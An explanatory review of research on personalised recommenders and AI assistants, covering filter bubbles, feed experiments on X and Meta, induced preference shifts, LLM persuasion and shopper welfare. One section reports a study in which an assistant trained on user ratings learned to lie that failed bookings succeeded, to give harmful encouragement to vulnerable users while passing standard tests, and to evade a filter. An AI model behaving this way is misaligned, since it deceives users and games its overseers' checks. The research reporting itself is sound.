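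Switching from balanced to slanted suggestions raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points, and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. If people had chosen at random, the switch would have changed the share by about 12 points. In every group, liberals and conservatives picked videos on their own side 4 to 5 points more often than they would have by chance. The suggestions therefore affected people's choices at least as much as their preferences did. But the researchers decided how slanted the suggestions would be, so the comparison can't show how much of the narrowing on YouTube itself comes from its algorithm.

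It is hard to compare the effects of algorithms with those of people's own choices, because a person's choices today depend partly on what an algorithm showed her last year. If she follows an account because it kept appearing in her feed, a researcher who later looks at the accounts she follows will count it as her own choice.

### Whether less variety changes opinions

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This substantially changed the political content they saw and reduced their time on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Other experiments on Meta's platforms studied the effect of posts from like-minded sources and also found no effect on attitudes.

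These results count against the idea that a feed's algorithm keeps people polarised from day to day, but they don't capture slower or wider effects. Milli and colleagues note that the researchers measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the change, and altered the feeds of only some users. If engagement ranking leads politicians and journalists to write angrier posts, people with chronological feeds will see those posts too, and comparing the two groups won't reveal that effect.

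The video experiments by Liu and colleagues test narrowing more directly, because they varied the balance of viewpoints and little else. Across four experiments with 8,883 people, slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on what they thought. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the three main experiments could reliably detect attitude shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right.

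Opinions on the two issues could still shift, despite these small effects. When the researchers started moderates on a liberal or a conservative video, the choice of video made a difference two or three times as large as the smallest effect they could reliably detect. One persuasive video apparently did more than an extra like-minded suggestion on each later page.

A fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which a recommender serves ever more extreme material. Participants watched sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so, and again the increase barely affected their views. Liu and colleagues also analysed transcripts and found that YouTube's actual recommendations led from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones.

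The main weakness of the experiments is their short duration. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, which is long for a persuasion experiment but short compared with ten years of watching YouTube. The experiments also covered only two issues, and many Americans have already made up their minds about both. The results make it unlikely that slanted recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of people, but Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects that build up over years or occur in small, vulnerable groups.

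### When removing hostility helped

One experiment did change how people felt about their political opponents, by targeting hostile posts instead of one-sided ones. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, recruited 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension reordered their "For You" feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes, and such posts made up about a tenth of everything participants saw.

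Participants used their normal feeds for three days. For the next week, some had hostile posts moved far down their feeds, while others had extra hostile posts added. Two comparison groups kept their normal feeds. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Change to the feed | Hostile posts seen | Warmth towards the other party after the experiment | Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) |
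|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts pushed down | −91% | +2.1 | −5.1 |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.5 | +5.1 |

Piccardi and colleagues calculate that Americans' feelings towards the other party take about three years to cool by two degrees, about the size of the warming in their experiment. The study doesn't show how long the effect lasts, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The changes in anger didn't show up in the final survey.

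In one half of the experiment, the added posts agreed with the participant's own politics, so the feed also became somewhat more one-sided. In the other half, the extension pushed down hostile posts from either side, and the effect was about as large. Hostility is therefore a more likely cause than lack of variety. A platform could reduce hostility without showing anyone more posts from the other side, and 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

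### What X's algorithm did to political views

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues helps explain why switching off an algorithm can appear to have no effect. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks; 4,965 completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

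| Outcome | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched the algorithm on | Effect of switching on (points) | Effect of switching off (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
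| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows a political activist | 12.0% | 14.4% | +2.3 | −0.7 |

The effects come from unrounded figures, so some differ slightly from the gap between the two percentages. The rise in following activists in general was not quite statistically significant, but the rise in following conservative activists was. None of the effects of switching off were significant, even though about three times as many people took part in that comparison. Neither switch affected party allegiance or affective polarisation, and the combined measure of the two moved by less than 0.01 standard deviations either way.

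#### Why switching off did not reverse it

Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists they had never seen, and some began to follow those activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in the feeds of those who hadn't. People who switch the algorithm off after years of use still follow the accounts it led them to, so they continue to see much of the same content.

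This would also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. Participants had used the algorithm for years before the researchers removed it, so the experiment measured the effect of removing it, not the effect it had already had.

Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may be more easily persuaded, or may react differently to unfamiliar posts. The pattern remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on characteristics such as age, sex and education, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. The data on followed accounts also cover only 2,387 participants, and the data on final feeds only 599.

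A separate experiment supports the idea that the accounts people follow affect their views. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. Some participants could also earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about the creators' posts. Around the election, the policy views of these participants were about 0.1 standard deviations further left than those of people with the same incentive to follow creators who avoided politics. They kept watching after the payments ended. The political mix of everything else they saw hadn't noticeably changed, so the effect probably came from the followed accounts themselves. Most people aren't paid to remember videos, so the experiment shows that followed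 accounts can shift political views, but not how often an algorithm causes such a shift.

#### Why this is not a filter bubble

A filter bubble shows people more of what they already believe, which might move left-wing readers further left and right-wing readers further right, widening the gap between them. An algorithm might instead push both groups to the right by the same amount, leaving the gap unchanged. X's algorithm resembled the second case in what it showed users, since it raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

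Its effect on opinions was less even. Republicans and independents appear to have shifted, while Democrats hardly moved. In the example, that would put the two readers at −2 and 3, widening the gap to 5. The sample was too small to test such differences reliably, but positions on particular issues may still have moved apart even though affective polarisation didn't change. If they did, it was because one group found the same push more persuasive, not because each group saw only its own ideas.

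More variety is a sensible remedy for a feed that repeats people's opinions back to them. It would do less about a feed that favours one side for everyone, because users can't detect that bias from their own feeds and may even notice more views they disagree with. X's owner and code have both changed since Twitter's early days, so the size and direction of the effect in 2023 may not hold now.

### Assistants in place of feeds

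Most research on filter bubbles does not cover AI assistants. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) classified 144 articles and recorded filter bubbles as an outcome in social media and online shopping, but not in generative AI.

Selective exposure could work differently in a conversation. Someone who types a few words into a search engine gets a page of links and can see from the headlines that people disagree. Someone who asks an assistant "Why do rent controls fail?" has put her opinion into the question and gets one answer, which may accept that opinion. Her next question builds on that answer. The assistant can therefore narrow what she learns even if it has no stored information about her.

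Memory could make this narrowing worse by slanting an assistant's answers towards a user's views even when she asks a neutral question. Jain and colleagues studied students' conversations and found that models that could accurately describe a student's politics gave explanations closer to that student's views. In PRISK, a user profile reduced the number of useful options in an answer. Both results concern single answers. To find a filter bubble in the sense of Michiels and colleagues, a researcher would have to follow people for months, check whether the answers they receive cover a shrinking range of viewpoints, and compare those answers with the ones an assistant without memory gives to the same questions. To show polarisation, the researcher would also have to find that people's opinions had moved apart.

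An assistant could equally well broaden what people read. If an opponent of rent control asks for the best case for it, the assistant can set that out in a few seconds, which is quicker than finding a good columnist who supports it. But that depends on the reader asking, or on the developer making the assistant present opposing views by default on contested questions.

### What is left of Pariser's thesis

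The claim that personalisation reduces variety holds only for particular systems and particular kinds of variety. It fits X's feed in 2023 if variety means different kinds of source, though the cause may be ranking by engagement rather than personalisation. It also fits assistants that tailor advice to a detailed profile. There was no sign of reduced variety in the Netflix experiment, where better predictions in a large entertainment catalogue led people to more titles and spread the audience beyond the biggest hits.

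Nobody has shown that algorithms generally narrow what people see more than people's own choices do. The evidence from Facebook and YouTube mostly suggests that people's own choices narrow it more, but it probably understates the algorithms' effect because it counts every followed account as a free choice.

The claim that personalised feeds polarise people has the weakest support. In experiments, making recommendations more one-sided for half an hour hardly changed people's views, and removing the algorithm for up to three months didn't make them less polarised. Effects over many years are still possible, but no experiment so far could have detected them. Feeds can still change what people believe and how they feel about each other. The clearest cases involve a ranking that favoured one side for everyone and the amount of hostility in the feed, and both problems can occur without personalisation.

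## How personalisation can change what people want

People often come to like olives, opera or true crime through repeated exposure, but most models of recommendation treat a person's tastes as fixed and the recommender's job as finding out what they are. Every recommender causes some preference shifts, which are changes in what a person wants that result from what a system shows or says. These shifts are more troubling when a system's score improves as tastes move in a particular direction, because training can then favour whatever moves them that way, even if nobody at the company intended it.

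### Why a far-sighted recommender gains from changing a taste

Suppose a recommender picks 20 videos for a man, one after another, and counts a success each time he watches one to the end. The probability that he finishes a cookery video stays at 0.6. For celebrity gossip, the probability starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.05 with each gossip video he is shown, up to 0.9.

| Videos shown so far | Expected successes, always cookery | Expected successes, always gossip |
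|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 16.2 |

A recommender that considers only the next video compares 0.6 with 0.5 and picks cookery. The comparison is the same each time, so it never shows gossip and the man's taste never changes. A recommender that maximises the total over all 20 videos does better to show gossip from the start. It falls slightly behind at first, draws level at the fifth video and finishes 4.2 successes ahead. If training covers enough sequences, the recommender will learn that those full of gossip score higher, without needing any concept of taste or influence.

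A short-sighted recommender has no incentive to change a person's taste, but it can still change one by accident. If gossip had started at 0.65, the recommender would have shown it first and kept showing it, and the man would have ended up with the same new taste.

Platforms have good reasons to optimise for long-term engagement, since return visits are more informative than session length. But a system that maximises engagement over months can also increase it more by changing its users than one that maximises it over a single session. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards such long-term systems. Developers usually build them with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise the total reward from a series of actions.

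Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. The platform may have more videos for them, or a strong liking may produce more engagement than a mild one. A recommender's predictions also improve if people become more predictable, as Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*.

The arithmetic would be the same if the second topic were string quartets instead of gossip, and many people would then call the result education.

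### A model of how tastes move

The example simply assumes that showing something makes people like it more. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give a rule for how this might happen. As in matrix factorisation, the user has a vector p and the item a vector q. Here both have length 1, so the user's affinity for the item, p · q, runs from −1 to 1. After the user consumes the item, her new taste points in the direction of

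p + η (p · q) q

where η is a positive number that sets how impressionable she is. If she likes the item, her taste moves towards it. If she dislikes it, her taste moves away. The stronger her reaction, the bigger the move.

Suppose η = 0.1 and a woman has a faint liking for jazz, an affinity of 0.2. If a recommender repeatedly plays her the same kind of jazz, the rule raises her affinity to 0.47 after 10 plays, 0.81 after 20 and 0.96 after 30. If she had started with a faint dislike of −0.2, her affinity would be −0.81 after 20 plays. Dean and Morgenstern call getting high ratings "an almost trivial goal" because, under this rule, a recommender only has to find something she mildly likes and repeat it.

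Dean and Morgenstern ask whether a recommender can give people things they like without changing their tastes. They prove that it roughly can, if the catalogue is varied enough, by choosing at random from a mixture of items whose effects on taste cancel out. For example, it could play equal amounts of folk and blues to a listener whose taste lies exactly midway between them. But finding the right mixture requires knowing the listener's taste, and the recommender learns that taste by playing songs, which changes it. Dean and Morgenstern work out conditions under which the recommender can still recover the listener's original taste.

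Strong shifts can happen without personalisation. Earlier research cited in the paper applied the same rule to a population in which everyone consumes the same content, and the population split into two opposed camps. The rule leaves out boredom, which works in the opposite direction, as when people tire of a hit song they have heard too often. The rule is useful for tracing the consequences of an assumption about people, but it doesn't establish that the assumption is right.

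### Estimating shifts and penalising them

Carroll and colleagues want designers to estimate how a recommender would change people's tastes before releasing it. Their method starts with logs of the lists users saw and the items they picked. A neural network learns to infer from each user's history the preferences that best explain their next choice. This inference requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

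The network can then simulate a recommender that nobody has used yet. It estimates a user's current preferences, takes a list from the new recommender, simulates a choice from that list, adds the choice to the user's history and starts again. Repeating this for many users forecasts how their tastes would change.

A designer can't tell from a forecast alone which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they trust and treat any large departure from these as suspect, so they don't have to define bad changes. One safe shift is no change. Another, which they call the natural shift, is how tastes would drift if a recommender picked items at random. This serves as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

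During training, they score every item the user picks three times and add up the results:

score = value under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under natural preferences

The designer can give the three terms different weights, which can change which option scores higher. In the example with 20 videos, suppose the designer adds only the value under initial preferences, with the same weight as the value under current ones. Cookery then scores 12 + 12 = 24 and gossip scores 16.2 + 10 = 26.2, so gossip still scores higher. Cookery would score higher only if the initial preferences had more than 2.1 times the weight of the current ones.

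Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight and tested the method on simulated users. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
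| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement, meaning value under users' current preferences. But judged by the tastes users started with, the value of what they ended up choosing was slightly negative. The penalty kept their tastes much closer to the safe shifts. It also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30% that Carroll and colleagues call slight.

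The last column overstates the penalty's benefit, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise exactly that sum. More impressively, the method still worked when the recommender had to rely on estimated tastes. After training on the network's simulated users, the penalised long-horizon recommender scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The network's own estimate for the unpenalised recommender was far too high, at 7.17, but its estimates ranked the two correctly.

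These results don't show that real platforms shift tastes this way. The simulated users followed an economic theory in which people partly choose convenient preferences, and the researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable so that a long-horizon recommender would benefit from creating those tastes. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice.

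### Which preferences should count

The three terms in the score reflect a dispute about which preferences should count. If only a person's preferences after the change count, a recommender can replace her tastes wholesale and do nothing wrong, provided she likes the result. Counting only her earlier preferences would imply that a woman who has learned to love string quartets has been harmed. The natural shift is meant to avoid both problems, but it depends on a random selection, which reflects whatever is in the catalogue. On a site where most videos are gossip, the natural shift would be towards gossip.

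Ashton and Franklin think that penalising the wrong kind of preference shift is promising, but that neither a random baseline nor an analysis of causes can identify which shifts are wrong. They argue that a recommender needs information about people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, including how they may be changed. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. He would welcome a recommender that changed his taste by gradually introducing him to mushroom recipes, so one that kept his taste the same would be working against what he wants.

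One objection to any rule against changing preferences is that all learning changes them. A documentary about bees can make someone want a garden, and a librarian can change what people want to read. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) reply that people also have preferences about how their preferences change. They accept learning and deliberate self-improvement, but not influence that leaves a person unable to understand why her preferences changed. This distinguishes the librarian from a subliminal advertisement. It is less helpful with an ordinary feed, because a viewer who learns a lot from the bee documentary usually doesn't know why it was recommended to her.

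Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before it shows something likely to change a person's tastes, much as film classifications warn people about what a film contains. It could also tell a user that it has inferred she likes 1970s musicals and ask her if that is right. A general instruction from the user, such as "help me get into cooking", is more realistic than asking about every item, which would be impractical on a feed that shows hundreds of videos a day.

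They concede that a recommender could get round such a rule by changing the meta-preferences first, but they expect this to be harder because meta-preferences are more stable. For example, a burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. Nobody knows how much harder changing meta-preferences would be over several years.

Appealing to considered preferences doesn't settle the dispute either. Franklin and colleagues point out that treating calm reflection as the standard is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true wishes emerge when they are most emotional. They also warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a man who half-heartedly wishes he liked opera may be happy with football.

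A change in what someone wants is hard to object to if they would have welcomed it beforehand, endorse it afterwards and understand what caused it. If they judge the change differently before and after it happens, better data about their clicks can't determine which judgment is right.

### The sleep reminder that kept people up

Good experiments on how recommenders change real people are scarce. In one of the most striking, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get people off their phones by asking 28 celebrities to record friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it ranked these videos higher between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of users. The boost stopped once a reminder had appeared in a person's feed.

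*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 users who had the boost with 100,000 who didn't. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher and total use 2.18% higher in the group with the boost. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six more weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

Only 18.5% of the group with the boost received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the other group. If the whole effect came from the extra people who saw one, their late-night use nearly doubled. That is a very large response to one short video in a feed of about 400 a day, which is a reason to run a second experiment before relying on the exact size of the effect.

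Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender learned from the way people responded. Before the campaign, it had shown some users little celebrity content, so it had little data showing that they liked it. Their reactions to the reminders supplied that data, and the recommender changed their feeds accordingly. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games had a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than in the comparison group, and books had a 2.4% smaller share. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had previously appeared alongside celebrity content. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranking didn't cover, stayed the same.

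Their evidence on who responded most is weaker. They expected feeds to change most for people who were already getting a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this, but the differences between groups were too small to be statistically reliable.

On this account, the recommender discovered a taste people already had, but usage logs would look much the same if the extra celebrity videos had created it. People also watched a larger share of what the platform recommended in almost every category, which could mean the recommendations had improved or people had grown more attached to the app. Luo and colleagues consider attachment less likely but can't fully rule it out.

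The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a brief change to a feed can have lasting effects through what the recommender learns, much as X's algorithm had lasting effects through the accounts people followed. It is weaker evidence that people's preferences changed. Luo and colleagues describe the new feeds as better matched to users, but they didn't measure sleep or well-being, and a better-matched feed may be bad for someone who is scrolling late at night instead of sleeping.

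### Training an assistant on users' approval

An assistant could acquire a similar incentive if its developer trained it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using small, now well-outdated models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. Training made highly rated kinds of reply more likely, and the researchers repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

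The model had almost always behaved well before this, but it learned harmful behaviours within a few rounds. It learned to report that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed and the user couldn't see the error. It also learned to encourage drug use or theft in users who wanted encouragement.

One of the tests closely resembles the example with the gossip videos. Simulated users asked the assistant whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it at first and rated the assistant's later replies more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic, but it shows how training can reward an assistant for changing what a user decides to do.

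The assistant could also treat people differently. In one version of the experiment, only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The assistant learned to recognise these users and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. A company that checked only average behaviour would have missed the problem.

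Attempts to prevent this had limited success. Adding examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant began to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

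The researchers had no real users, and they chose situations in which approval and good advice would conflict. They tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, where the incentive to influence users should be stronger, but the training was too unstable to test this properly.

The general concern became less hypothetical in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement, which suggests that most users may be harder to exploit than the simulated ones. Even so, the 2% experiment showed that an assistant can also learn from a minority of users.

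### Whether tailoring makes an assistant more persuasive

An assistant can also change people's minds because someone has told it to. Many people fear that personal information would make it much more persuasive, since it could give each person the argument most likely to work on them. Early results seemed to support this fear. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 people and found that messages from ChatGPT had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile.

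A year later, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, such as age and education, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81.2% higher than with a human debater who had no such details. This well-known figure combines the effect of the details with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person. Compared with GPT-4 without the details, the odds were 48.7% higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04), but an *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) changed the P value to 0.07. The experiment is therefore compatible with a large benefit from personal details and with none.

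Another experiment with GPT-4, reported in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that political messages tailored to people's personal attributes were persuasive, but no more so than generic ones. Using more attributes didn't help. The best argument for a policy may be much the same for everyone, or GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stress that their null result doesn't prove that tailoring can't work, and that better models or methods might make it more effective.

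The largest study found a small benefit from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved their ratings by 8.34 points on average.

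| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Use information about the person | 0.43 |
| Train the model with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Tell the model to offer facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choose replies with a second model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Hold a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

The researchers tried three ways of using personal information, including special training, and none increased persuasion by more than 1 point. More than a third of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later, but that effect came mostly from packing the conversations with claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

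Its size makes this much better evidence than the earlier experiments, but it doesn't show that knowing about a person is nearly useless for persuading her. In a conversation, people explain what they think and why, and even a model with no profile can respond to that. The 0.43 points measure what a profile adds to a conversation that already adapts to the person. The participants also talked to the model for only nine minutes on average, whereas an assistant with memory may have months of conversations to draw on.

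Personal details may matter more when people have no settled opinion. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The researchers had assigned the model a ranking to recommend, regardless of merit or the participant's opinion. For half the participants, the model linked its arguments to their job, income, household and values. It used the same evidence and recommended its assigned ranking in both groups.

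With this tailoring, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it, and the changes tended to be towards the model's. Participants noticed the tailoring and said it had influenced them more, but they didn't rate the model as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. Matching the model's style to their personality had no reliable effect.

The result is worrying because the advice was arbitrary, but tailoring had no detectable effect on how likely people said they were to invest. Their stated likelihood of buying moved towards the model's favourite, relative to its least favourite, by 27.6 points with tailoring and 27.4 without. People can easily swap two unfamiliar companies in a list when no money is at stake. The experiment shows that personal details can change a close decision, but not that they would change where people put their savings.

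Researchers can't rely on people's own judgement of what persuades them. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that readers rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their personality, but it did not measure whether their views changed. In the charitable giving experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), an assistant's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

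*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports an experiment in which a thousand British adults discussed a controversial topic with GPT-5, which argued for or against it. People trusted the model more and rated it as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they changed their views more when it disagreed with them. This is partly to be expected, since an assistant that repeats a person's opinion gives them little reason to change it. An assistant tuned to win high ratings could therefore change fewer minds on the topic discussed. Each discussion lasted no more than five minutes, which is too short to find out whether the trust that comes from agreement makes people easier to persuade about something else later.

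## How much personalised recommendations benefit users

A recommender can make wrong predictions about people, or even change what they want, and still leave them better off than if they had searched a huge catalogue alone. The best evidence of this comes from online shops, where researchers can see what people looked at, what they paid and what they returned. Video services and learning apps mostly measure how much people use them, and use can grow even as each visit becomes less valuable to the user.

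### Putting a price on a good recommendation

Economists measure a shopper's gain by consumer surplus, which is the most she would have paid for a product minus what she paid. A shopper who would have paid $120 for a chair and buys it for $90 has a surplus of $30. If she spent $5 worth of time looking for it, her net gain is $25. A ranking can increase that gain by leading her to a chair she likes better, a cheaper one, or the same one sooner.

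Nobody can observe the $120, so researchers infer such values from people's choices. In a simple model, a shopper's utility from product j is

uⱼ = vⱼ − αpⱼ

where vⱼ measures how well the product suits her, pⱼ is its price, and α is how much she minds paying another dollar. If shoppers pick an oak chair and a pine chair equally often when the oak one costs $10 more, the oak is worth about $10 extra to a typical shopper.

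Clicks indicate what searching costs her. Suppose she has found a decent chair, and opening another product page takes $2 worth of her time. If there is a 20% chance that the next chair is worth $15 more to her, she can expect to gain $3 and should look. If the chance is only 10%, she can expect to gain $1.50 and should stop. Many studies use a general version of this rule by the economist Martin Weitzman, which gives each unopened product a threshold z, where the expected gain from looking equals the cost c:

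c = E[max(u − z, 0)]

The shopper opens the product with the highest threshold first, and stops once she has found something worth more than every remaining threshold. In the 20% case, the threshold is $5 above the chair she already has, so she looks. Researchers then estimate the tastes and search costs that best explain what people opened, what they bought and when they stopped looking.

People's reasons for opening a product's page can differ from their reasons for buying it. In *Online Search and Product Rankings*, Compiani, Lewis and colleagues (2022) give each product one score for attracting clicks and another for leading to purchases. They conclude that a shop that wants to maximise consumer surplus should promote "diamonds in the rough", products that people like once they have looked but would not have opened on their own. A ranking based on clicks would place these products low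 on the page.

Consumer surplus still measures revealed preference, in dollars. If a man buys an exercise bike and never rides it, the model counts everything he seemed willing to pay as a benefit to him.

### What happened at a furniture shop

*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) uses a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer showed some shoppers personalised rankings and others a single list of bestsellers. Shoppers who saw personalised rankings searched more and bought more.

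Neither result proves that shoppers were better off. In an experiment with 555,800 customers of another shopping platform, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that people searched more when the homepage recommendations became less relevant. Shoppers may therefore search more because the recommended products look promising or because they don't. Being able to search also limits the harm from bad recommendations, so a fall in clicks on recommendations overstates what shoppers lose.

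Donnelly and colleagues estimated a model of search and purchases and found that personalised rankings substantially increased consumer surplus. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) note in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* that some shoppers gained much more than others.

Donnelly and colleagues also used the model to infer what the retailer's algorithm was optimising for. It ranked profitable products higher than their appeal to shoppers could explain, so it must have given some weight to profit, but not enough to cancel the shoppers' gains. They suggest that retailers may have a reason to put shoppers first, since satisfied customers come back.

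The retailer, an American furniture company called Wayfair, also ran a longer experiment on what shoppers did after a purchase. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports on 9 million shoppers who saw either personalised or bestseller rankings between January 2020 and December 2021. With personalised rankings, shoppers were 10% less likely to return a product and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category.

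Returns are better evidence of a benefit than purchases, because customers have used the product by then. The 10% reduction is relative, so if shoppers would otherwise return 10 of every 100 products, they now return 9. Return rates also miss some dissatisfied customers, because returning furniture is a nuisance and some people keep pieces they regret buying. Repeat purchases are harder to interpret, since shoppers in the personalised group also saw better-matched products on later visits. Both studies used the same retailer, so they support a general claim less strongly than studies of two separate companies would.

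Korganbekova and Zuber also estimated what would happen if a browser deleted people's browsing history after seven days of inactivity, as Safari may do. The recommender's predictions became almost 50% less accurate, and consumer welfare in the model fell from $25 to $18. People who cared most about price and found searching most burdensome lost the most. The $7 difference is the value of the older browsing data, not of personalisation as a whole. It also excludes what shoppers might pay to avoid being tracked by a furniture retailer.

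### When sellers raise their prices

In an experiment like Wayfair's, shoppers in both groups normally face the same prices. If everyone got personalised rankings, sellers might charge more, and comparing the two groups would not show this increase.

Suppose one traveller wants a quiet hotel and another wants nightlife. If both see the same list, two hotels compete for both travellers and each charges $100 a night. Personalised lists put each traveller's preferred hotel at the top, and the better match is worth $20 a night to each of them. But each hotel's guests are now less likely to switch over a few dollars, so both hotels raise their prices to $125. Each traveller gets a more suitable hotel but is $5 a night worse off overall.

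Kaye (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, uses hotel searches and bookings at Expedia, a travel site, to simulate a switch from a non-personalised ranking to one based on data including each traveller's past purchases. If hotel prices stay fixed, consumer surplus rises by 2.3% of booking revenue, or about $0.9 billion when scaled to all of Expedia's bookings in 2013. Once hotels adjust their prices, consumer surplus falls below its starting level by 5% of booking revenue, or about $2 billion. Hotels sell 4.5% fewer rooms but make 4.9% more profit, and travellers lose nearly twice as much as hotels gain.

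Hotels don't need to know anything about an individual guest for this to happen. They charge everybody the same higher price, so a ban on personalised prices would not prevent it.

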